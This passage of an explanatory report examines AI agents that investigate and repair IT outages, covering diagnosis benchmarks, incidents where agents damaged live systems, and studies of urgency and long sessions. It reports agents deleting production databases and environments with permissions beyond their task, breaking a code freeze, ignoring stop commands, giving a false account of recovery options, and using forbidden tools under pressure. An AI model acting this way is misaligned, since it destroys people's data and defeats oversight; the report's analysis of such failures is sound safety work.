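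The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. All six were open models that a company can run on its own machines, with between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best model named both the faulty part and the type of fault among its three guesses in 36 percent of cases on the easier application and 9 percent on the harder one. The smaller models had most of the failures in managing the investigation. But the largest, Command R+, was among the worst for anchoring and self-contradiction, so a bigger model does not necessarily avoid these problems.

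### Evidence that agents never find

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues at IBM (2026) found a different weakness in agents working on injected IT faults. The decisive evidence had usually never entered the agent's context, because the agent had not looked at the faulty part or had not asked for the right records. The agent had the evidence and ignored it in only a small share of cases. If that holds elsewhere, the missing front-end setting is a more typical failure than the wrong password, and telling an agent to weigh its evidence more fairly would often not help.

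The IBM team also showed that the order of an investigation matters. Without adding any information, they rearranged the steps so that the agents first followed the paths leading from the symptoms to the real cause. The agents' score for correct diagnosis in most of their repeated runs improved by 14 to 70 percent, depending on the model. The team concludes that early wrong beliefs persist despite later evidence.

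This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the SREGym case studies, because the experimenters changed the order themselves. One flaw is that they needed to know the answer to choose the order, and going directly to the faulty part may be a clue that it matters.

The agents were also unreliable from one run to the next. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the steadiest model in the study, diagnosed 89 percent of the faults correctly in at least one of several runs, but only 74 percent in most of its runs. During a real outage, an operator cannot easily tell whether a particular run has produced the right diagnosis.

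### Newer models with fewer instructions

More recent models do much better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 recorded failures from eight public collections to compare three simple set-ups, which leave the investigation to the model, with five published agents whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance. One simple set-up sent the model a single package of evidence, another let it query the recorded data, and the third was the programming agent Codex, which writes its own analysis code.

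With three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups named the right component first in 65 to 77 percent of cases on average, compared with 16 to 53 percent for the published agents. The figure was 6 to 39 percent for older statistical methods, which use no language model. For Codex, it was about 87 percent with the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol and also with GPT-6 Astra.

One of the 90 cases shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. In a test shop, the shopping-cart service could no longer reach the inventory service. The cart reported many errors, but the inventory service reported none because it was no longer receiving requests. One of the published agents classed the fault as a general incident and followed a procedure that never reads logs, so it named the cart as the cause. Another traced the failing requests and also stopped at the cart. The model with free access to the data searched the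 logs and found 1,291 lines in which the inventory service had refused a connection. It also found that requests to that service had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none.

Bi and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the fixed steps cause the lower accuracy. To show this, they would need to remove the steps from one of the published agents and test it again. Among the published agents, those with fewer fixed steps were not always more accurate.

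Their comparison of models complicates the IBM finding. When the team replaced GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, with Sol, the share of correct first answers rose by 14 to 18 percentage points, but the share of cases in which the agent ever queried the faulty component rose by only two to five points. Most of the improvement must have come from using the evidence better, because Luna already queried the faulty component nearly as often as Sol. Whether agents mainly fail to find evidence or fail to use it probably depends on the model and on how the test presents the data.

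Letting a model reason for longer helped much less. Agents made more queries and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but gained only 2 to 4 points. According to the researchers, the model mostly did not use the extra queries to change its answer. This might be fixation in Luna, which was wrong in nearly a third of cases and so had many answers to correct, but a model whose first answer is right should keep it however many more queries it makes.

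These results are not directly comparable with SREGym's. The agents only had to name the faulty component, whereas SREGym also requires agents to identify what is wrong with it. The agents also worked from recordings of failures, so they could not try a repair and learn from it when it failed. A high score on recordings therefore doesn't show how the same model would behave after several failed repairs.

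This comparison leaves out several of the strongest models. Bi and colleagues could not afford to include Anthropic's Fable and Opus models or Google's Argon. Clark and colleagues tested only Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on SREGym's live systems, so their results don't cover the GPT-6 models either. They note that Cognition and the monitoring company Datadog have both reported SREGym results for products they launched in October 2026, but the companies ran those evaluations themselves.

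### Keeping a suspected cause apart from the evidence

An agent can also pick up a wrong theory from a person. Bug reports often include a guess at the cause, which is then in the agent's context from the first step. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments with driverless mining trucks at Volvo, in which a single agent fixated on causes suggested by the person filing the report. Although a stopped truck differs from an online outage, engineers in both cases have to work back from a symptom to a software fault.

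In their remedy, one model first rewrites the report as a neutral description of what happened, without the suspected cause. Up to four analysts, each a separate session of the same model with its own method, work from this description. For example, one draws a tree of possible causes and another traces the program code. Only a fifth analyst sees the reporter's theory, and it has to look for evidence both for and against it. The system then merges similar answers and ranks an answer higher if several analysts reached it independently.

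The researchers compared a group of analysts running on Claude Sonnet 5 with a single agent that had the same model and tools, using 12 past incidents whose correct repair they knew. The group listed the faulty file among its top three answers in 10 cases, and the single agent did so in 8. The group cost about $8.69 per incident and the single agent 94 cents.

In one incident, a truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had seen the truck briefly exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the truck checks for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the burst of speed had switched off the check. The single agent followed the reporter's theory in all three of its answers. In the group, an analyst that was given a neutral description without the theory found the real fault. The description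 still mentioned the burst of speed, which the analyst needed to work out what had happened.

The other cases are less clear-cut. In one, the reporter's theory was wrong and the single agent did not simply adopt it. In another, only the analyst who saw the reporter's theory produced the right answer, so discarding the theory would have lost that answer. Giving the theory to one analyst seems better than showing it to everyone or discarding it. But ranking answers by agreement has a weakness. In the ramp incident, it put the right answer third because only one analyst had found it.

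The group's lead of two cases out of 12 could be luck, as Seegers and colleagues recognise. The comparison is also unequal, because one group investigation cost Volvo as much as about eight runs of the single agent. Agents' answers vary so much between runs that some of the improvement might come from having more tries. Running the group with and without the reporter's theory in everyone's context would isolate the effect of hiding it.

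Simple set-ups beat agents with fixed procedures, but this doesn't necessarily count against assigning a method to each analyst. Volvo's analysts could still query the code and logs for themselves, and a method that suited an incident poorly affected only the analyst assigned to it. A single fixed procedure that omits the logs would keep every analyst from using them.

Jha and colleagues propose a remedy aimed more directly at failure to update a diagnosis. Ordinary software keeps a list of the system's parts and records whether the model currently labels each one as the origin of the trouble, a symptom of it, or healthy. When the model changes a label, the software makes it re-examine the neighbouring parts. For example, the model might first label a database that has run out of memory as an origin. If it later finds that a surge of customers was overloading everything upstream, it has to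 re-examine the database and can relabel it as a symptom.

The software also guards against the opposite error. If the model keeps changing its diagnosis of a part, the software marks that part as undecided so the investigation can't loop endlessly. The IBM team reports that this design scored, on average, seven times as high as ordinary agents for consistently correct diagnoses. The design changes several things, including how the agent searches, so the forced reconsideration may account for only some of the gain.

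### The missing human comparison

After describing the password case, Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer "would be able to form multiple hypotheses and investigate concurrently" until they found the real cause. Their study had no human participants, so they did not measure this contrast.

The remark compares a single agent with people at their best. It describes a good team, such as Etsy's, better than it describes a person working alone. Some reactor crews and doctors in simulators also got stuck on one diagnosis. Software can work in parallel without much difficulty too, as Volvo's analysts show.

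People might still do better on these problems. An experienced engineer may think of passwords at once when a database accepts a connection but then fails to serve a program, and many engineers would check a disk that returns read errors. That advantage would come from knowledge and would not show that people hold more hypotheses at a time.

SREGym is open to anyone, so a researcher could have experienced engineers each work alone on the same problems as the agents, with the same tools and 30-minute limit, half of them with disturbances. The researcher could record how many explanations each engineer tested and how long each kept a wrong diagnosis after contradictory evidence appeared on the screen. The engineers would first need time to learn the test applications, because someone who has run a service for years knows things about it that a newcomer or an agent would not.

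### What a wrong AI diagnosis does to the engineer

Many companies have a person approve an agent's repairs, so a wrong diagnosis does harm partly by misleading the engineer who reads it. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at Meta that investigates outages and leaves the mitigation to people. They argue that it is worse for the agent to give a plausible answer without good support than to report that it could not find the cause. An engineer who gets that report carries on investigating, whereas following up the poorly supported answer may take scarce time and delay the mitigation.

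The argument is persuasive, but the team offers it as a reason for their design, not as a measured effect. It would also explain why accuracy alone is a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. Diviner found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored investigations and gave a useful direction in 60 percent. For the engineers handling the rest, an answer of "unknown" would have very different consequences from a confident wrong answer.

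At Meta, outages where the Diviner agent assisted took about 52 percent less time from detection to mitigation. But Meta didn't assign outages to the agent at random, so those outages may have been easier, or the teams that adopted the agent may already have been better prepared. An average can also hide harm to some engineers. If the agent saves 30 minutes in most outages but adds an hour to a few, the average still improves.

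Diviner's designers try to prevent unsupported answers. The agent has to link each finding to evidence that an engineer can look up. It must treat a failed query differently from an empty result, because a search that timed out is not evidence that an error didn't happen. It may use past outages to form hypotheses, but not as evidence about the current one. These rules should make a wrong diagnosis easier to catch if the engineer has time to open the links. The agent typically offers its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes, when the engineer may have few ideas of her own to compare it with.

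In the Volvo study, which bears on the question but doesn't answer it, two engineers read the agents' findings and rated how useful they would have been. Neither rated any of the 12 timelines of events as likely to mislead them. But both already knew the correct repair, so the timelines could not mislead them, and hindsight may have made the helpful entries stand out. They also disagreed about the diagnoses. One accepted at least one of the top three answers in nine incidents, the other in only four. If two engineers who know the answer differ this much, an engineer who doesn't know it may have real trouble judging an agent's diagnosis during an outage.

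An experiment to test whether wrong AI diagnoses cause fixation would need engineers who do not know the fault. Each could work on several injected faults, receiving a correct AI diagnosis for some, a plausible wrong one for others and none for the rest, in random order. If a wrong diagnosis only wasted the few minutes needed to check it, engineers would finish slightly later with one than with no diagnosis. If it caused fixation, they would keep to the agent's theory even after seeing evidence against it, and some would never find the fault. Showing the diagnosis only after engineers have written down their own first hypothesis might reduce the harm, just as a team might show a newcomer the graphs before explaining its theory, but it would also delay the help when the agent is right.

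## AI agents that damaged live systems while trying to fix them

In SREGym, an agent that makes a bad repair only spoils a test run. Companies also let agents change live systems, and since July 2025 several users have reported that agents deleted something important. The best-known cases involved general programming agents, not products built for outages. In the best-documented case, the agent was fixing a small problem in a test environment, and its repair caused an outage.

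### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes before customers see them. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Crane, described what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

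The agent found that a credential, the secret a program uses to log in to another system, did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that it needed a token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single delete command, which within nine seconds erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

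On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway did have another copy. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps backups at a separate site in case of disasters, but that the deletion had made them look unavailable on its screens. Once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane, the company restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.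 Much of the disruption therefore came from the delay in finding out that a good copy existed.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that its set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. His reply doesn't fully answer Crane, who also wanted to limit what a token could do. The tokens Abdelwahab describes differ in which systems they reach, so one limited to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete its live database.

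They agree about how Railway handled deletions. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but a program that sent the same instruction directly to Railway's servers could not. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirmed that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

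Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", while Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. The database would have survived if the agent had not chosen to delete it, if the token had not allowed the deletion, or if someone had been able to undo it.

### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending. Two months later, Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. Four people familiar with the matter told him that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

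A senior AWS employee said engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue without intervention" in two outages, which the employee called small but entirely foreseeable. This suggests that Kiro was repairing something, but Rosner-Uddin's sources did not describe the fault. Employees told him that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in both cases had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

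Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless someone changes that setting. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands.

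The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's rebuttal never mentions the deletion, so it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The accounts could both be true if Kiro made that choice and its permissions allowed the deletion to go through. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions *could* have deleted the environment, but whether one *would* have depends on what the fault was and what else Kiro could have tried.

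Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review changes to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding this safeguard afterwards is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. That seems unfair, because peer review is also a standard protection against human error. It would catch a bad plan from either a person or an AI, so Amazon's decision to adopt it doesn't show which was at fault.

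Amazon's statements about the other outage are more confusing. The company first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later rebuttal, the company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second event affected only an internal system, but Amazon did not explain this.

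Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the engineers' meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was using an agent from Replit to build an application that used a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. When he returned to the project, he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

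This is less clearly a failed repair than the other two cases. The selected messages and screenshots that Lemkin published do not establish what the agent was trying to fix when it ran the command. They do show that the freeze was only an instruction in the text the model received, with no software enforcing it. The agent broke a freeze again seconds after Lemkin posted about the problem, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

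The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. He tried it anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation plainly said that rollbacks also reverse database changes. Replit's chief executive responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and promising a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

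### Milder actions, pressure and long sessions

None of these cases is a documented example of an agent escalating from gentler repairs to more drastic ones. Crane mentions no attempt by the agent to correct the credential or ask him about it before looking for a token. The public accounts of the Kiro and Replit cases do not include what the agent tried first.

The PocketOS agent may also have judged deleting a volume to be a mild action. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it answered that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Engineers often delete and rebuild parts of a test system, because customers don't depend on them. If the agent's answer is right, it misjudged which system it was changing more than how drastic the change was.

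GitLab's engineer ran the right command on the wrong server, whereas the PocketOS agent apparently sent the command it intended but was wrong about what it would affect. A clearer command prompt might have stopped the engineer, but the agent would have needed information about the volume or a token without access to live data.

Nobody seems to have been hurrying the agents. Crane calls the task routine, Lemkin had ordered his agent to stop, and the accounts of the Kiro case mention no deadline. The engineers may have been under pressure, however. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that some Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, although Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Busy engineers may be more willing to let an agent work unsupervised, but no one has linked this to the December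 outage.

Only Lemkin is known to have worked with his agent for a long time. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he spent about 100 hours on it over roughly nine days. But he worked in separate sessions, so we can't tell from the total how much earlier text the model was receiving when it deleted the database. Crane does not say how long his agent had been running.

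### What an agent's explanation is worth

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the Replit agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This reply is weak evidence that agents and people make bad decisions in emergencies for the same reason, because the way a language model answers such a question makes its account unreliable.

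The model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in its context. It was trained on a great deal of human writing, and people who have caused a disaster often write that they panicked. The model could therefore write that it panicked whether or not anything resembling panic had affected the deletion. A reader named edzieba made much the same point in a comment under the Tom's Hardware article. The calculations behind the delete command happened at an earlier step and mostly left no trace in the text, so the model may have no access to them when it writes its explanation.

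Lemkin's question also contained much of the agent's answer. He asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it admitted to each of these things. He then had it rate the severity of what it had done, and it gave itself 95 out of 100. A contrite tone was a natural response to these questions.

Some of what an agent says after an incident can be checked against other evidence. The Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, which Lemkin could test in minutes. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering his data. An agent's explanation of why it ran a command can certainly be wrong too, given that this agent was wrong about a documented feature.

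Crane gives his agent's statement more weight. He calls it "the agent on the record, in writing" and treats it as an admission that the agent broke every rule it had. But the rule it quoted at greatest length forbids destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent violated the purpose of that rule, but its statement exaggerates how directly the rule applied. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises treating the details with some skepticism because some of them come from the chatbot.

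The statement is still useful as a list of claims to check. The saved record of the agent's commands could confirm the claim that it never read Railway's documentation. That record would also be the best place to test the claim about staging. If the agent had written before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, this wouldn't prove a mistaken assumption, but it would be much better evidence of one than an answer the agent gave to an angry customer afterwards.

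We can't tell from the word "panicked" whether anything in the model corresponded to it. People's explanations can be unreliable too, as Alice's memory of the Etsy outage suggests, but when GitLab's engineers reported frustration, they were at least describing a state people are known to have.

An experimenter can also copy a model's saved context and ask each copy a different question, which is impossible with a person. One copy might be asked "Did you panic?" and another "Which instruction did you misread?" If the first answered that it had panicked and the second that it had misread an instruction, at least one explanation of the deletion would be false or incomplete. Consistent answers would be more reassuring, though the model could still be repeating the same plausible story.

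### Too fast to interrupt

An agent can get to the point of sending a delete command far more quickly than a person can, though the command runs at the same speed for both, as GitLab's engineer found. An engineer who hits a login problem might need ten minutes to find a token and work out how to use it. In that time she may have second thoughts, or a colleague may ask what she is doing.

If Crane had glanced at his agent's output every five minutes, he would have had a 3 percent chance of looking during any given nine seconds, and he would still have needed time to understand the command and stop it. At that rate, he would have checked on an engineer twice in those ten minutes.

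TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which close watching might not have helped either. A developer had asked Claude Code to carry out 11 repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The first ten went well, but the last required clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 shortcuts to the developer's working files. The clean-up followed the shortcuts and deleted the files they pointed to. In under two minutes it removed about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live, and it also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them. The source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm.

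If the agent had asked permission to delete an old test folder, the developer would probably have agreed. Requiring approval is much less effective at stopping actions that look harmless but have hidden effects than at stopping ones that look dangerous.

A person who notices in time also needs a way to stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected an assistant called OpenClaw to her email after it had worked well on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop, according to 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox does not depend on how the model responds, unlike a typed command, which is only more text for the model to process.

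Abdelwahab argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. These cases do not support his claim. Claude Code stopped on its own and told the developer, "I broke something," while the engineers at Knight Capital kept changing a system that was losing millions of dollars a minute. Abdelwahab may be right about what usually happens, but he gives no figures.

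Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works even when no one is watching. With it, PocketOS would probably still have had an outage, but Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he saw it. A delay suits deletions because the old data can stay in place in the meantime. It would not have helped Knight, because each mistaken trade was final.

Crane proposes requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the name of the volume, would not work because an agent can type it. Approval by text message would work as long as the agent could not read the messages. Each request also takes a person's attention, and engineers who receive too many may start approving them without reading them, much as they stop noticing unimportant alerts.

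Speed is mostly an advantage when an agent only reads information. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms. In one case, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and less than 14 minutes later the agent had produced a diagnosis and a recommendation for the on-call engineer to decide on. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9 percent only read information. At that rate, an investigation with 200 calls would include about six that might need a person's permission, which is few enough to consider properly. A wrong diagnosis can still mislead the engineer, but the agent has not yet changed anything.

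### Why these cases give no error rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells security software for AI systems, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker involved. It is hard to judge from this count how dangerous agents are without knowing how many tasks they performed. The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents had carried out a million tasks on systems they could damage, and about one in 530,000 if they had carried out 100 million. The number of similar failures that went unreported is also unknown.

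The famous cases also drew attention because an agent that deletes a database and then apologises makes a good story. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. When an engineer deletes a database, the company may have little reason to tell anyone, and GitLab was unusual in publishing its notes.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It gave no figures, and the few public cases cannot confirm or refute the claim. A fair comparison would look at people and agents doing similar work with similar permissions, and count damage the same way for both. Even a complete list of failures would be misleading if companies gave agents the routine jobs and kept the delicate ones for people.

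Early reports can also blame an agent for damage it did not do. After Railway had a major outage in May 2026, a customer trying to recover from it reported that Railway's AI agent had replaced a volume full of data with an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). More than a week later, a Railway employee replied that the data was still on the volume and that the outage had corrupted the database's log. The employee did not say whether the agent had also attached an empty volume.

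## What urgency and long sessions do to language models

The deletions at PocketOS and Replit show little about how urgency or a long session affects an agent, but experimenters can vary both. Some have told agents that a deadline is close or that a company is losing money, and others have measured accuracy as a session gets longer. Urgent prompts and long sessions are the closest counterparts in a language model to time pressure and fatigue.

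### Urgent messages and forbidden tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs that an agent could in principle finish with either of two tools. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. One forbidden tool, for example, forcibly raised access rights to read some logs. The permitted tool always failed with an error the agent could not fix, so the agent had to use the forbidden tool, keep trying or give up.

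The agents also received up to 12 messages, each more pressing than the last. In the tests of time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages came from increasingly senior senders, starting with an automated system and ending with top executives. Other tests used financial losses, shrinking resources or threats to replace the agent. The table gives the share of tests in which an agent used the forbidden tool.

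| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, with a harmless name for the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The models could identify the rule, answering "no" more than 99 percent of the time when asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed. Renaming the tool made several models far more likely to use it, even though its function and the warning about it stayed the same. That is worrying for outage work, where a command that destroys data may have a name like "reset" or "clean up".

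These figures do not isolate the effect of urgency, because a test with pressure could last 156 turns, while one without it lasted at most 12, and the permitted tool kept failing throughout. If GPT-4o had the same small chance of using the forbidden tool on every turn, whatever the messages said, 4.7 percent over 12 turns would become about 46 percent over 156, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives only 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual figure, so the longer test cannot fully explain that model's result.

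Sehwag and colleagues report that over 90 percent of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message. This is limited evidence that the messages mattered, because the software sent the next message whenever an agent gave up. GPT-4o gave up at about half the pressure levels, so many of its turns came right after a message anyway. A better comparison would give some agents the same number of turns and errors, but with neutral messages instead of pressure.

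Whatever the cause, the agents escalated their interventions, moving to a more harmful tool after a milder one had failed. The public accounts of real deletions do not establish that pattern.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives a clearer comparison of a task with and without urgent wording. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After several searches, the agent booked a flight "as an exception" and cited the urgency. When the urgent wording was left out, the agent again found no suitable train but refused to break the rule.

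Across the study's tasks, GPT-4o's average score for following rules fell from 71 to 55 percent under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69 to 47 percent. These averages combine the effects of urgency and difficulty, because the high-pressure tasks also put the user's goal in conflict with the rules.

Jiang and Tang then kept the urgent wording and the record of failed attempts away from the model that made the plan. Gemini's fall shrank from 22 points to about 13, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 17 to 15. They conclude that the violations come from the perception of pressure rather than the difficulty of the task, but the GPT-4o results hardly support that. When they asked GPT-4o to review its plan for violations, its fall grew slightly, from 17 points to 18.

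Models differ too much for a weakness under pressure to be treated as a fixed property of the technology. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets and found that they broke ethical, legal or safety rules in 0 to 62.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models in PropensityBench and in Jiang and Tang's experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so those results may not hold for the models companies were using in late 2026.

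### When the time limit is real

A real time limit reduces the number of checks an agent can make, whereas an urgent message does not. Suppose an agent needs two minutes to diagnose a fault and nine minutes to try each repair and watch the result, and each attempt has a 40 percent chance of working. A 30-minute limit allows three attempts and a 78 percent chance of recovery. A 15-minute limit allows only one attempt, so the chance falls to 40 percent even though the agent's judgement is no worse. The 30-minute limit that Clark and colleagues set in SREGym probably had this effect on Stratus, which made fewer repair attempts when disturbances slowed it down.

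Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. The software deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute, the speed of human speech. In one condition, the agents saw the time limit once, at the start. In the other, they also saw how many seconds were left at every turn.

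OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when given the time limit once and 32 percent when given a countdown. The offers were about equally good either way, but the agents accepted them much more often with the countdown.

The agents could negotiate well enough. A typical message of 93 words used up 37 seconds, so even the shortest time limit allowed about six messages. When the limit was five messages instead of a number of minutes, the same model reached a deal 99 percent of the time.

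Haste is often the danger for a person in an outage, but these agents failed because they did not hurry. A language model receives no signal that time is passing unless the software puts one into its context. In a later batch, repeating the original limit at every turn raised the deal rate only from 2 to 7 percent, while the countdown raised it to 23 percent. Telling the model to estimate the remaining time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but slightly lowered the rate for GPT-5-mini. Sehgal and colleagues had no human participants, so we don't know how well people would do without a clock.

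Repeated reminders that the deadline was approaching, with an instruction to act urgently, worked better than stating the number of seconds. But a negotiator near a deadline should accept a decent offer, whereas an agent in an outage might respond to the same words by trying a riskier repair. An operator would probably do better to tell the agent how much time remains and give it a rule for what to do when time runs out, such as handing over to an engineer.

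Longer reasoning can also hurt performance. When it knew only the total time, Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached a deal in 31 percent of negotiations with its reasoning switched off and in none with it switched on. With reasoning on, it spent so long reasoning that it ran out of time after very few messages. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a similar result from another test with a simulated clock, where more reasoning effort lowered scores on time-sensitive tasks. Longer reasoning also made Bi and colleagues' agents only slightly more accurate, so the delay could outweigh the benefit for a company in Knight Capital's position.

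Training may help models work within time limits. In *Timely Machine* (2026), Qwen3-8B failed to finish its reasoning when the researchers cut its time limit by a quarter. A model trained to check the remaining time with a tool adjusted its reasoning and finished more of the tasks.

### Why long sessions go wrong

A long task fails more often than a short one even if the model gets no worse along the way. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, a run of 100 steps will be entirely right only 37 percent of the time. To find something like fatigue, an experimenter has to show that the hundredth step is more likely to be wrong than the first.

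*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on long runs of a task that needs no planning, in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. Accuracy on each step fell as the run went on. Mistakes already in the context caused further mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

A language model continues its own earlier text, and in its training text, work that contains several mistakes probably tends to contain more. If an outage agent wrongly writes that a restart fixed the database, its later steps may also build on that claim.

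Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that it disappeared in "thinking mode", where a model generates reasoning before it answers. This is encouraging because many newer agents work that way. However, reasoning may not also protect an agent's diagnosis, because a theory about an outage can't be recalculated at any point the way a running total can. The IBM team found that early wrong beliefs persisted in agents investigating IT faults.

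Telling the models to check their own work did not solve the problem. Deleting all but the most recent turns improved accuracy in an experiment on one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. But the task was to keep a running total, which requires only the previous total and the next number. An outage agent whose older turns were deleted might lose the record that it had already tried a repair and that the repair had made things worse.

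Relevant facts can also become harder to retrieve. A model weights the parts of its context differently as it produces each word, and a fact from the beginning competes for weight with everything added since. Jiang and Tang had agents plan trips over more than 50 steps, without urgent messages or corrections. The plans met fewer of their requirements than in shorter sessions, and the drop was larger for the user's own conditions, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones.

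*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* distinguishes keeping a running count from handling the current step. Its models reliably updated a written counter at every step until the researchers inserted blocks of extra text, which disrupted the count far more than the work on the current item. An outage agent could read the latest log correctly but lose track of how many times it had restarted a server. Ordinary software could keep that count for it.

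*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) is the best-known evidence about long conversations, but it is harder to interpret. It compared 15 models on six kinds of task. In some runs a model received complete instructions at once, and in others a simulated user revealed them over several turns. Performance was 39 percent lower on average in the multi-turn runs. The models' best performance fell somewhat, but the main change was that they became less reliable. When a model went wrong in a conversation, it did not recover.

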